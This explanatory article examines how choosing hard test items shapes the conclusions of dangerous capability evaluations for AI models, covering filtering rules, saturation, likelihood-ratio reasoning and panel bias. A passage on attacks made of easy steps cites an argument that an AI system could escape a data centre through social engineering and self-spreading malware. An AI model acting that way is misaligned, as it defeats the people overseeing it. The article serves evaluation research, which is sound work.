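# How selecting hard test items changes the conclusions of dangerous capability evaluations

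## Dangerous capability evaluations and the three ways of selecting hard items

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, for example with a biological weapon, a cyberattack or large-scale manipulation. Suppose a test has 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones, and a model correctly answers all the easy questions and 5 of the hard ones. The same answers give a score of 85% on the full set and 25% on the hard questions alone. Anyone deciding whether to release the model, and with what safeguards, needs to know which score is relevant to the risk.

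Evaluators call each scored unit of a test an item. In a biology test an item is usually a question, in a cyber test it is a hacking task, and in a persuasion test it is a topic put to a participant. The item pool, here the 100 questions, is the full set of candidate items before the evaluator removes any. The hard subset, here the 20, is the items the evaluator keeps because models or people fail them, or because experts judge them difficult.

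### Who runs the evaluations and what depends on them

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the capabilities that need assessing: cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, psychological manipulation, AI research, and autonomy. *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for a common testing framework, credits Shevlane and colleagues with a general scheme for evaluating extreme risks, and Phuong and colleagues with turning that scheme into tests of a model's ability to hack, spread copies of itself, and reason about itself.

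Developers test their own models for dangerous capabilities. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, covers biological knowledge and experimental design, and warns that these two areas leave out other capabilities that could matter in real use. Governments also test models. The AI Security Institute, a British government body founded in 2023, has tested more than 30 leading systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its methods range from automatically graded questions to simulated computer networks and trials with human volunteers. Outside groups test models too, often before release. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that one unreleased model outscored every human expert on some of its tests, but the results were less conclusive on tasks that required the model to use tools.

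The results matter because developers have tied safeguards to them. A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger protections. One threshold in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For such models the company plans filters for dangerous content, access controls and continual attempts to break its own defences. Version 3.4 replaced this version in July (Anthropic, 2026).

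OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* excludes persuasion from them, so no score on a persuasion test can reach either one. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can build working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August, internal evaluations of a coming model, Astra, and expert assessments led the company to conclude that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI then moved testing into isolated environments, tightened network access and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new rules.

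Anthropic's threshold refers to people with roughly an undergraduate science degree, and OpenAI's refers to well-defended targets. Neither is defined as a score, but an evaluation produces one, the percentage of items the model gets right. Someone has to argue from that score that the model lacks the capability described in the threshold (a rule-out claim) or has it (a rule-in claim). The choice of items is an often unstated premise of that argument.

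### Uplift, baselines and the ends of the scale

Most evaluations give their items to the model alone, but an uplift study gives them to people to measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with the model than with other resources, such as the internet. Participants in the assisted arm work with the model, and those in the control arm work without it. In one such comparison by AISI, non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet.

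A human baseline is the score of people, often experts, on the same items as the model. AISI wrote two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, both designed to be difficult. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. A model that scored 45% on both would score above the biologists and below the chemists, and each comparison depends on how hard AISI made the questions.

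Scores also can't show differences between test takers at the floor of the scale, where nearly everyone fails, or at the ceiling, where nearly everyone succeeds. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives an example of both. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the simulated network, while the two Astra models did so in every completed run. Those success rates alone can't show which Astra model is better at hacking.

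A test is saturated when the best models score as high as it allows. A familiar example is MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading models have passed 90 on MMLU and that recent reports on such models often omit it, though a developer may also leave out a test because of its cost or to protect the developer's image.

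*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark, a fixed test used to compare models, as saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and also close to the highest score anyone can be expected to reach. To measure the first condition, the paper divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, which gives a ratio R. The saturation index is exp(−R²), so it approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error.

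Suppose five models score between 92% and 95% on 400 items. Akhtar and colleagues discount large tests by calculating the standard error with the square root of the number of items, here 20. The standard error is then about 7.8 percentage points, R is about 0.39, and the index is 0.86, which falls in their "high" band. Without the discount, the standard error is about 1.7 points and the index is 0.05, which they would call "low". In their own checks, dropping the discount barely changed the ranking of benchmarks, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band.

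The index treats the two ends of the scale alike, so five models scoring between 5% and 8% on the same test would also get 0.86. Akhtar and colleagues call this condition stagnation, because the models have bunched together without mastering anything. An evaluator who replaces a test where models score near the top with a harder one where they score near the bottom is no better able to tell them apart.

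### How an item gets into the hard subset

In difficulty filtering, the evaluator tests a panel of chosen models or people on every item in an existing pool and drops the items the panel answers correctly. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study with contributors from LASR Labs and AISI among others, applies a rule of this kind to science, mathematics, coding and cyber tests. Its panel is the three most capable models of the preceding six months. Items that all three solve count as saturated, and all others count as unsaturated. If all three models had solved exactly the 80 easy questions in the invented pool, this rule would have produced the hard subset of 20.

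The rule can also use partial credit. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests business judgment and not dangerous capabilities, had Claude Haiku 4.5 attempt each question five times, and a model from another company graded the answers against a checklist. It kept a question only if the answers met, on average, no more than 60% of the checklist. Difficulty filtering selects questions that are hard for the models used as the filter. Haiku is the smallest line of current Claude models, so a question that passes this filter can still be easy for a stronger model.

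In adversarial collection, people write questions and test them on a model. A question is kept if the model gets it wrong. If the model gets it right, the writer can revise the question and try again. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a collection of mathematics questions, used a looser version with five models and accepted a question only if at most three of them solved it. Its organisers also asked contributors to avoid questions that models failed for the wrong reasons, such as mistaking a variable named π for the number. A writer whose only aim is to make the model fail can do so as easily with an ambiguous question as with a difficult one. Unlike filtering, which selects from existing items, adversarial collection produces new items that fit the weaknesses of a particular model.

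In expert curation, specialists write, select or approve items for their difficulty and their relevance to the harm in question, whether or not any model has failed them. The Virology Capabilities Test is the best-known biological example. According to TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, its questions present an experiment, often with an image, and ask what went wrong or what to do next. The test was designed to cover knowledge that matters for competent laboratory work and is difficult to find on the web, and other experts reviewed the questions. Because experts judge the difficulty, such items can be hard for people but easy for models. This has already happened with AISI's question sets, on which the best models now beat PhD holders by a wide margin.

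Real tests often mix these methods. People wrote the *EuroExec* questions, which were then filtered using a model. A published score "on hard items" can therefore cover items selected by a panel's answers, one model's failures, a specialist's opinion or some combination, and a reader has to find out which.

### Why evaluators want hard items

Evaluators select hard items mostly because the old tests have stopped working. Akhtar and colleagues put 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied in the high or very high bands of their saturation index. The exact count deserves little weight because the bands depend so much on the discount, but the general picture fits what others report about biology. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found in June 2025 that all the publicly described biological risk benchmarks had saturated rapidly, including those built to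 capture practical laboratory skill. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a statistical model that places the ability of test takers and the difficulty of items on one scale. They concluded that many biology tasks no longer provide information about current models and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones.

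An evaluator whose tests are saturated has reason to want harder items. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its policy, wrote that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. It can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the passes alone do not establish that the risk is high. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that most tests of autonomous research are also saturated, and that Anthropic based its judgment of Claude Opus 4.6 primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Anthropic (2026) calls its assessments for this threshold more subjective than it would like.

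Easy items also don't help compare strong models. Suppose a second model in the invented example solves all 80 easy questions, the same 5 hard ones as the first model and 5 more hard ones. The two models score 85% and 90% on the full pool, and 25% and 50% on the hard subset. The gap grows from 5 to 25 percentage points on the hard subset, but the same five questions account for it in both cases.

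Items outside the hard subset add little information, and they are expensive if people have to answer them. At half an hour per item, a specialist needs 50 hours to supply a baseline for the whole pool and 10 hours for the hard subset. Writing new items also takes specialists. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models the problem formally. In the model, an item best separates the top systems when its difficulty matches their capability. Its power to separate them falls as the two diverge, so an item far beyond every model is as useless for ranking as one that every model solves. That power also shrinks as the item leaks into training data. As models improve, useful items must become harder, and Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost of these items rises at an accelerating rate because few people can write them. The acceleration is an assumption of the model, and the supporting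 evidence on the price of expert labour comes from micro1, a vendor in that market. Still, it seems right that harder items cost more to write.

There are other remedies for saturation besides harder items. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks with more items tend to be less saturated, and that expert-curated benchmarks tend to be less saturated than others of similar age, though curated benchmarks also tend to be newer and the two effects are hard to separate. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* takes a more radical approach and tests whether items that every strong model solves still provide information about ability. In its experiments, a judge model compared pairs of transcripts, the full records of how two models reached correct answers, and the researchers used these comparisons to predict ability on harder items. Across 16 models, the prediction error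 was 5.3 times smaller than that of a baseline that assigned every new model the average ability of the previous generation. But in tests on earlier periods, judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025, and sudden jumps in capability are what a danger test most needs to catch. Checking the predictions also still required a set of items that the best earlier models had not all solved.

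## Stating the risk claim before choosing how hard the items should be

An evaluator who wants harder items should first write down the claim the result has to support. It may be a rule-out claim, a rule-in claim, a trend across generations of models or a comparison between models, and these call for items of different difficulty. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) similarly recommends finding the capabilities that matter for a threat, deciding the level at which each becomes dangerous, and then designing the tests.

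A rule-out claim needs items no harder than the attack, and preferably easier. A model that can't spot the mistake in a written laboratory protocol probably can't coach a beginner through months of laboratory work, so failing the small task is evidence against the large capability. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published with the model in February 2026, Anthropic described its rule-out tests as "early proxies of each threshold". Once a model passes such tests, they can no longer rule out the capability. Opus 4.6 roughly reached the scores Anthropic had set in advance for ruling out automated AI research. Anthropic relied instead on a survey of its staff, in which no one thought the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher.

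A rule-in claim, which says that a model has a dangerous capability, needs items at least as hard as the attack, so that a harmless model would almost never pass. A model that passes easier items may still be unable to carry out the attack. Anthropic tested how well a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without safety training could run an influence campaign. The score fell in the range the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation, but the company noted that the test appeared saturated.

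Tracking a trend in capability requires items spread over a wide range of difficulty, so that each new model scores between the floor and the ceiling. Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, when given 30 tries at each. Anthropic wrote that it could no longer use its existing cyber benchmarks to track progress. Items near the models' ability work best for comparing models, but they may be far easier or far harder than anything an attack requires, so a large gap between two models on them doesn't show that either is dangerous.

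The same test can be good at detecting one level of danger and useless for detecting another. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), which presents a mathematical model of this kind of testing, defines sensitivity separately for each level. Sensitivity to a level is the rate at which testers detect that a system can reach it, ignoring any tests for higher levels.

Since its policy changed in February, Anthropic has put less emphasis on the labels "rule-in" and "rule-out". In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether the model passes the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, and it applied the safeguards anyway. Even without those labels, readers of a score need to know how much a pass or a fail should change their minds.

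### How difficulty changes the value of a pass and a fail

Suppose that, before any testing, a new model has a 10% chance of being "dangerous", meaning it has the capability described in the threshold. On a moderate test, 90% of dangerous models pass and so do 50% of the others. On a very hard test, the rates are 50% and 5%. Among 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 would not.

| | Moderate test | Very hard test |
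|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that pass | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Other models that pass | 450 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Chance of danger after a pass | 90 in 540, about 17% | 50 in 95, about 53% |
| Chance of danger after a fail | 10 in 460, about 2% | 50 in 905, about 5.5% |

A pass on the moderate test raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to only 17%, because harmless models pass it so often. A pass on the very hard test raises that chance much more, but a fail lowers it less, because half of the dangerous models fail too.

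The general rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which dangerous models produce a result divided by the rate at which other models do. With a prior chance π and a likelihood ratio LR, the chance of danger after a pass is

1 / (1 + ((1 − π)/π) × (1/LR))

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, uses this formula to calculate the likelihood ratio a tool needs for its warnings to be right at least half the time. At a prior of 10%, the ratio must be at least 9. The very hard test's ratio of 10 is just high enough, while the moderate test's 1.8 is far too low. If the prior were 1%, the ratio would have to be at least 99, and a pass on the very hard test would raise the chance to only about 9%.

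The pass rates here are invented, but the pattern is more general. In the simplest form of item response theory, making an item harder divides every test taker's odds of passing by the same number. On the moderate test, those odds are 9 to 1 for dangerous models and 1 to 1 for the others. Dividing both by 9 gives odds of 1 to 1 and 1 to 9, or pass rates of 50% and 10%. A pass then raises the chance that a model is dangerous to 36%, and a fail lowers it to 5.8%. The very hard test in the table does somewhat better because it also separates the two groups more sharply.

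Difficulty unrelated to whether a model is dangerous doesn't have this effect. Suppose ambiguous wording causes half of the models that would have passed the moderate test to fail it, whether or not they are dangerous. The pass rates drop to 45% for dangerous models and 25% for the others. A model that passes still has a 17% chance of being dangerous, but a fail now lowers that chance only to 7.5%.

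Developers often move to a harder test after their model has passed an easier one. A model that passes the moderate test and then fails the very hard one has a 9% to 9.5% chance of being dangerous, depending on how the two results are related. This is almost exactly its chance before either test, so a developer who reports only the second result makes the model look safer than it does when both results are reported.

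Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs, has a similar problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers using 520 trials to distinguish a model that produces harm once in 1,000 tries from one that does so once in 2,000. Finding no harmful outputs multiplies the odds of having the worse model by 0.77, and finding exactly one multiplies them by 1.54. Either result would change a starting probability of 10% only a little, to 7.9% or 14.6% respectively.

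### Two arguments about tests that are too easy

In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Righetti (2024) imagines the head of an AI company whose model scores in the top 1% on a Biology Olympiad. Sceptics reply that the model is only repeating what anyone could look up. Experts then write questions that a web search can't answer, and models do as well as PhD students. The sceptics now say that knowing facts isn't the same as adapting a protocol to a particular laboratory. The next test is to find the fault in a failed protocol. Models of the time scored well below PhD researchers on this test, though the researchers could use tools and the models could not.

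If a later model passed that test too, a beginner might still not know what to ask it or how to use a pipette. Even if a laboratory trial succeeded, people could object that the virus was easier to make than smallpox, or that the laboratory was better equipped than a terrorist's garage. Failing at any stage suggests that a model is safe, but people can still dispute whether a model that passes is dangerous. Righetti worried that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every available test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify expensive measures.

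Righetti proposed starting with a test that would convince people and working backwards. Non-experts would each get $50,000, access to a garage-style laboratory and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would have an AI mentor, and the other half would have only the internet. Companies and experts would agree beforehand on what result justifies action, although Righetti leaves open whether a 5% success rate would be enough or whether it should be 50%.

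Righetti's complaint fits the moderate test, where the chance of danger is 2% after a fail and only 17% after a pass. The proposed trial would probably work better than the very hard test, because a harmless model has few ways to get beginners through the whole process. If half of dangerous models and 1% of harmless ones passed the trial, a pass would raise the chance of danger to 85%. A fail would still leave it at 5.3%, so the trial can't replace the easier tests. The trial's strength comes from its realism as much as its difficulty, so an equally difficult quiz on obscure virology might work much less well.

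The prediction has partly come true. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, and that its own uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act.

In a 2025 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Arden Berg asked whether existing biological evaluations supported Anthropic's decision to put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Of the eight developers they looked at, four had apparently published no biological evaluations. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg considered a poor score on such questions a good sign that a model adds little risk, but they considered a good score "highly ambiguous".

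Their reasons concern the questions. One common set reads like a textbook quiz. Another tests whether the model can find errors inserted into public protocols, though an attacker could look up the correct version. They gave more weight to models beating experts on the harder and more practical Virology Capabilities Test, but remained sceptical of inferring uplift from such questions.

In the example's terms, the weaker question sets are even easier than the moderate test. If 99% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 10.9%, while a fail lowers it to about 1%. This fits the review's finding and the judgement on the Virology Capabilities Test, since fewer harmless models should pass a harder and more relevant test. Ho and Berg concluded that the evidence for danger wasn't strong but that Anthropic was largely justified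 in acting, and that reducing the uncertainty might take harder evaluations.

Whether a harder test is worth having depends on what the developer would do with the result. Suppose a safeguard is justified whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. The developer can use the moderate test to decide whether to install it, since the chance is 2% after a fail and 17% after a pass. The very hard test wouldn't change the decision, because the chance is still 5.5% after a fail. Now suppose the measure is a long pause in development that is justified only above 40%. Only a pass on the very hard test raises the chance that far. Righetti had the most expensive measures in mind, including a pause, while Ho and Berg were judging safeguards that Anthropic later said it could implement at reasonable cost. They all agree about what easy tests can show and ask for harder ones, but the case for harder tests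 is stronger for the measures Righetti was discussing.

An item that is very hard relative to one threshold may be only moderately hard relative to another. Anthropic has a higher threshold for models that could help expert-backed teams create new weapons with far worse effects than COVID-19. A model's failure on an expert's task is stronger evidence that it lacks this capability than that it can't help a beginner with a known weapon. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, Anthropic's claim that the model does not reach this higher threshold rests mostly on its failures in strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and technical guidance. Fewer than ten experts may have judged those failures.

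The reviewers agreed with the conclusion but suspected that one automated task, on designing RNA sequences, had given human participants two to ten times the model's resources. Giving the model too few resources makes a fail even weaker evidence against danger. If this halved both pass rates on the very hard test, the chance of danger after a fail would be 7.9% instead of 5.5%.

### Attacks made of easy steps

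A model could score zero on a subset of hard items and still be able to carry out an attack that needs only easy steps. AI Impacts' *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* argues that an AI system might escape from a data centre without being very capable. Simple social engineering (tricking people into acting against their own interests) can be surprisingly effective, and malware has long spread between computers without any high-level decision-making.

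The hard subset can also exaggerate the risk. Anthropic describes the weapons processes it evaluates as prone to failure, often with many bottleneck steps, and an agent attacking a simulated company network must also complete a long series of steps. Suppose an attack has ten easy steps and fails if any one of them fails. If a model completes each step 97% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes the attack about 74% of the time (0.97¹⁰). At 86% per step, it succeeds only about 22% of the time. Two models with these success rates could have identical scores on a hard subset, because the evaluator has removed the easy items on which they differ.

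The 86% model's 22% chance of completing the whole attack assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently. If all the steps succeed or fail together, it completes the attack 86% of the time. Allowing one retry at each step, with an independent chance of success on each try, raises the rate from 22% to 82%. But the attacker has to notice the failure, and the retry is useless if the model makes the same mistake every time.

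### Unreliability on easy items: *Humanity's First Exam*

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence on how often strong models fail at easy things. Its 544 questions are simple for people and come in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants that test the same ability. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and at least three of four people solved it without calculators or the internet.

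They ran 18 models on every question six times. Besides ordinary accuracy, they estimated the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all. This measure is strict because a question that a model solves on five of its six runs contributes a factor of only 1/3, since 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs avoid the error.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the family measure. On that measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. Small differences in single-try accuracy became much larger when models were scored on whole families. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on whole families, partly because it refused some questions.

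The single-try figures are the right ones for a chain of steps, because the family score already requires 16 correct answers. The top five models average about 97% on a single try and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.7%, which is close to the invented rates above. The assumption of independence is also fairly accurate for these questions. Among the top 12 models, family scores were only 1.9 to 7.8 points higher than they would have been if failures on the four questions were unrelated. Retrying would have helped less than in the simple calculation, because about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs.

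Kelly and colleagues contrast these errors with achievements such as OpenAI's formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes problem. An evaluation made up only of research-level problems would have missed the errors, so a model can score high on hard items and still make mistakes on easy ones. The study doesn't show how often such mistakes would make an attack fail, because its questions aren't attack steps and the models had no tools. The researchers also selected questions that models had failed, which makes the models look less reliable than they would on a random sample of easy tasks. However, most of the 18 models came out after that selection, so their own failures weren't used to choose the questions.

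Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and the top nine models scored 83% to 97% on text-only families but 64% to 89% on families with images. Perception errors might therefore hinder an attack carried out through typed commands less than one that depends on reading photographs of an experiment.

People aren't perfectly reliable either. On the original questions kept in the final set, a single person was right 90.8% of the time. At that rate, someone would have a 38% chance of getting ten independent steps right. People still complete long projects, presumably because they notice and correct many of their mistakes.

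Human and model accuracy were also negatively correlated (−0.64) across 19 kinds of task, so tasks that were easier for people tended to be harder for models. Models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest tasks for people. An expert who selects the steps of an attack that are hard for people may therefore leave out the steps at which a model is most likely to fail.

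## Choosing a selection rule and knowing what it removes

Selecting items by models' answers also has limitations. Evaluators mostly use four rules: keep the items that one model fails, those that fewer than a set share of a panel of models solves, those that non-experts with a search engine fail, or those that experts judge relevant to the harm. The first two take little human time and are easy to repeat when new models come out. The other two take more, but they better match the situation of an attacker, who already has a search engine and needs only some of what a biology exam covers.

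### Filtering with a single model

The simplest rule is to run one strong model on the pool and drop every item it gets right. The main argument for this rule is that the remaining items are usually harder for other models too. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined its side effects in an early study, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered four datasets that test ordinary language understanding, using each of 18 models in turn. MNLI and SNLI test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and the other two contain multiple-choice questions that require common sense.

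For each filtering model, the researchers trained many small classifiers on the model's internal representations of the text. They dropped an item if enough of the classifiers got it right, and repeated the process until a round removed few items. Then they scored all 18 models on the remaining items.

Stronger filtering models lowered nearly every score. Most models got 80% to 90% on the full MNLI set, but none got more than 45% on the items left by the strongest filtering model, where guessing would get about 33%. A few of the weakest models did slightly better as the filtering model became stronger.

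The order of the models also changed with the filter. Some of this was noise, because scores on the two sentence datasets bunched between 35% and 45%, where a few items can move a model several places. But when the filtering model and the scored model came from the same base (the pretrained model that developers train further for particular tasks), nearly all scored models fell several places and none rose, even though Phang and colleagues had trained the two versions separately.

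Adversarial collection seemed to have a similar effect. RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on two rounds of questions that people had written to defeat it, while most other models scored about at chance. This evidence is weaker, because question writers had targeted only two of the 18 models. Human annotators also agreed less on the filtered items, so some of the difficulty may come from ambiguous wording or wrong answer keys.

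The same problem arises when a developer filters a dangerous capability test with its current model and then scores a successor that shares the same base model. The successor may look weaker than an equally capable model from another company, which could give false reassurance about its danger.

*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) criticizes such filtering because it can remove tests of skills that a task requires but the filtering model already has. In a set of hacking tasks, those skills might include writing simple scripts.

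They also point out that a model can do well on the kept items by making different mistakes from the filtering model, even if it makes just as many. Suppose model A solves 80 of 100 items and the evaluator keeps the 20 it fails. Model B also solves 80 but fails only items that A solved, so B scores 100% on the kept items and A scores 0%. Model C solves 90 and fails only items that A also failed, so it scores 50% on the kept items, although it solved ten more items than B in the full pool.

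Bowman and Dahl want tests to be much harder or much larger, because detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes far more items than detecting one from 80% to 81%. They would make tests harder through better item design. They see a place for adversarial methods in occasional competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid questions that defeat each of several systems. In such a competition, no single model determines which questions the others face.

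### Filtering with a panel

Using several models to select items makes the selection less dependent on any one model's mistakes. BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of programming tasks, requires, among other criteria, that fewer than half of a panel of models solve each task. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, dropped questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. Rules like these still remove items that most current models can solve, including any that test easy steps an attack depends on.

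It also doesn't fully solve the problem of scoring a model on items it helped to select. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that a panel member's own vote can lower its score on the kept items but can never raise it. Take a panel of four models, A, B, C and D, and keep an item if fewer than two of them solve it. Suppose the votes of B, C and D divide a pool of 100 items like this:

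| How many of B, C and D solve the item | Number of items | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Kept, whatever A does |
| One | 20 | Kept only if A fails |
| Two or three | 70 | Dropped, whatever A does |

A's vote matters only for the 20 items in the middle row. Suppose A solves 10 of these, and 2 of the 10 items that B, C and D all fail. The evaluator keeps 20 items: the 10 that B, C and D all fail, and the 10 in the middle row that A fails. A solves 2 of the 20 kept items, so it scores 10%.

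Now suppose an outside model, E, votes in place of A. E also solves 10 of the middle items, and A solves 5 of those and 5 of the 10 that E fails. The evaluator again keeps 20 items, this time including the 10 that E failed. A solved 7 of the 20, so it scores 35%. A's answers are the same in both cases, but its score is 25 percentage points lower when it votes.

The two kept sets differ only where A and E disagree. A's vote adds 5 items that A failed and removes 5 that A solved. Adding failures and removing successes can't raise an average, so the result holds for any panel, threshold and pool, as long as the evaluator scores the same answers that voted. If A's vote adds e items and removes r, and the evaluator keeps n items when A votes, A's loss is

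(e × s + r × (1 − s)) / n

where s is A's score on the items kept when E votes. Here that is (5 × 0.35 + 5 × 0.65) / 20, or 25 points.

The real losses are smaller. Li drew random panels from archived results, including those of 124 models on the 1,140 tasks of BigCodeBench. Each estimate compared two versions of a panel, one in which an outside model replaced a given member and one in which the same outside model replaced a different member. This canceled the general effect of changing a panel. On BigCodeBench, a model's own vote lowered its score by 4.07 points on a panel of 8 and by 0.39 on a panel of 96. On MMLU, the drop was 6.48 points with 8 models and 1.03 with 64. Doubling the panel roughly halved the drop on BigCodeBench but reduced it by less on MMLU. With a panel of 8, the drop is large enough to determine which of two similar models looks more dangerous.

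Asking the model again in different words removes only part of this loss. BigCodeBench presents each task in two formats, a detailed description inside the code and a shorter instruction. When panels of 8 voted with their answers to the first format, their members still lost 1.24 points on the second, about a third of what they lost on the first. A model that fails a task in one format will often fail it in the other. The proof doesn't cover this case, so the size and direction of the effect have to be measured.

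Models related to panel members also lost a little. Li compared eight-model panels in which four models came from one family with panels in which only one did. On the items selected by the panels with four, models from that family that weren't on the panel were at a disadvantage of 0.66 points relative to similar models from other families. This effect is much milder than the falls in rank that Phang and colleagues found, probably because half a panel influences the selection less than a single filtering model does. Larger panels didn't remove the part of a panel member's loss that came from the votes of other models in its family.

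Filtering seems to change the order of models mainly when they score close to chance. Li compared 75 models on all MMLU questions and on those that remain in MMLU-Pro. The order changed for 261 of 2,775 pairs, compared with 16 to 39 for random subsets of the same size. But the weaker models scored 24% to 27% on the remaining questions, and guessing among four options gets 25%. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30%, a cut-off chosen after the results were known, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, compared with 1 to 8 for random subsets.

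The Llama 2 family, which held four of the eight votes, was the other main source of changes. After adding models descended from panel members, Li found 36 statistically secure reversals, and in every one the model that fell behind descended from Llama 2. MMLU-Pro also reviewed the questions after filtering them, so the panel may not have caused all of the reversals.

These results give fairly good support for comparisons between strong models from outside the panel's families. They give less support to a developer who argues that its model is safe because it does no better on hard items than an older model already in use. If both models score near the guessing rate, their order on the filtered items is weak evidence of their order on the full pool.

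### A mild filter tested on new models

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* that filtering can do little harm. They started with 2,665 multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Taiwan and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. To check whether questions selected this way were also hard for models not used in the selection, they repeated it with six of the models and scored the seventh on the questions that were kept.

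Four mid-range models scored within 3 points of the average of the six models used to select the questions. Two stronger models scored 5 and 21 points above it, as expected. Qwen3.8-27B, which was not used in the selection, fell from 72% on the full set to 59% on the kept questions. This 13-point drop is within the range of drops for the models left out in turn.

The same scores are a real example of the effect Li describes. Llama-3.3-70B got 52.9% on the 1,505 questions selected by the other six models. Counting its own vote as well adds the 191 questions that only it failed, and its score falls to 46.9%. The other five models with both scores available lose 0.8 to 3.2 points.

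This rule can't change the ranking of the seven voting models. Huang and colleagues dropped only the 969 questions that all seven had solved, so each model lost the same number of correct answers. The gaps between their accuracy scores grew by a factor of 2,665/1,696, or about 1.6.

A model outside the panel can change position relative to panel members, because it may have failed some of the dropped questions. Qwen's two scores imply that it failed about 50 of the 969 dropped questions, and its filtered score doesn't count those failures. A panel member with Qwen's score on the full set would have scored 56% on the kept questions, 3 points below Qwen's 59%. Gemma-4-31B, a panel member, led Qwen by 1.9 points on the full set but tied with it on the kept questions.

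That is a small bias, and Huang and colleagues are right that the difficulty carried over. But their claim that the ranking held everywhere in the leave-one-out test is slightly too strong. Nemotron-Super-120B was 0.8 points ahead of Gemma-3-27B on the full set and 0.2 points behind when the researchers left each model out in turn. The result may also depend on how mild the rule was. A model's vote affected only questions that the other six had all solved, so a stricter threshold might have produced larger changes.

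The questions still separated models from one another, but most of them soon stopped being hard for the best models. When Huang and colleagues fixed the panel on 24 August 2026, its scores ranged from 46.9% to 74.6%. By 14 October, 22 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard scored above that range, and the best scored 91.6%.

### Rules based on search and expert judgement

Evaluators can't tell from a panel's answers whether an item matters to an attack or whether an attacker could already find the answer. Anthropic argues that evaluators should compare an AI model's usefulness with that of the most accessible alternative, the internet. The argument for dropping an item that a non-expert can answer with a search engine is therefore that it provides little evidence of uplift. The Virology Capabilities Test uses questions that are hard to look up for a similar reason.

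This rule removes public knowledge, even when it is essential to the attack. How much it removes depends on how skilled the searchers are and how long they have. If they get a whole day per item, the evaluator may drop items on which a model would save an attacker most of that day.

An answer that is hard to find can also be unimportant. Huang and colleagues first tried to keep only questions that required the source text, but abandoned that design after it left them with questions about registration fees and edition numbers.

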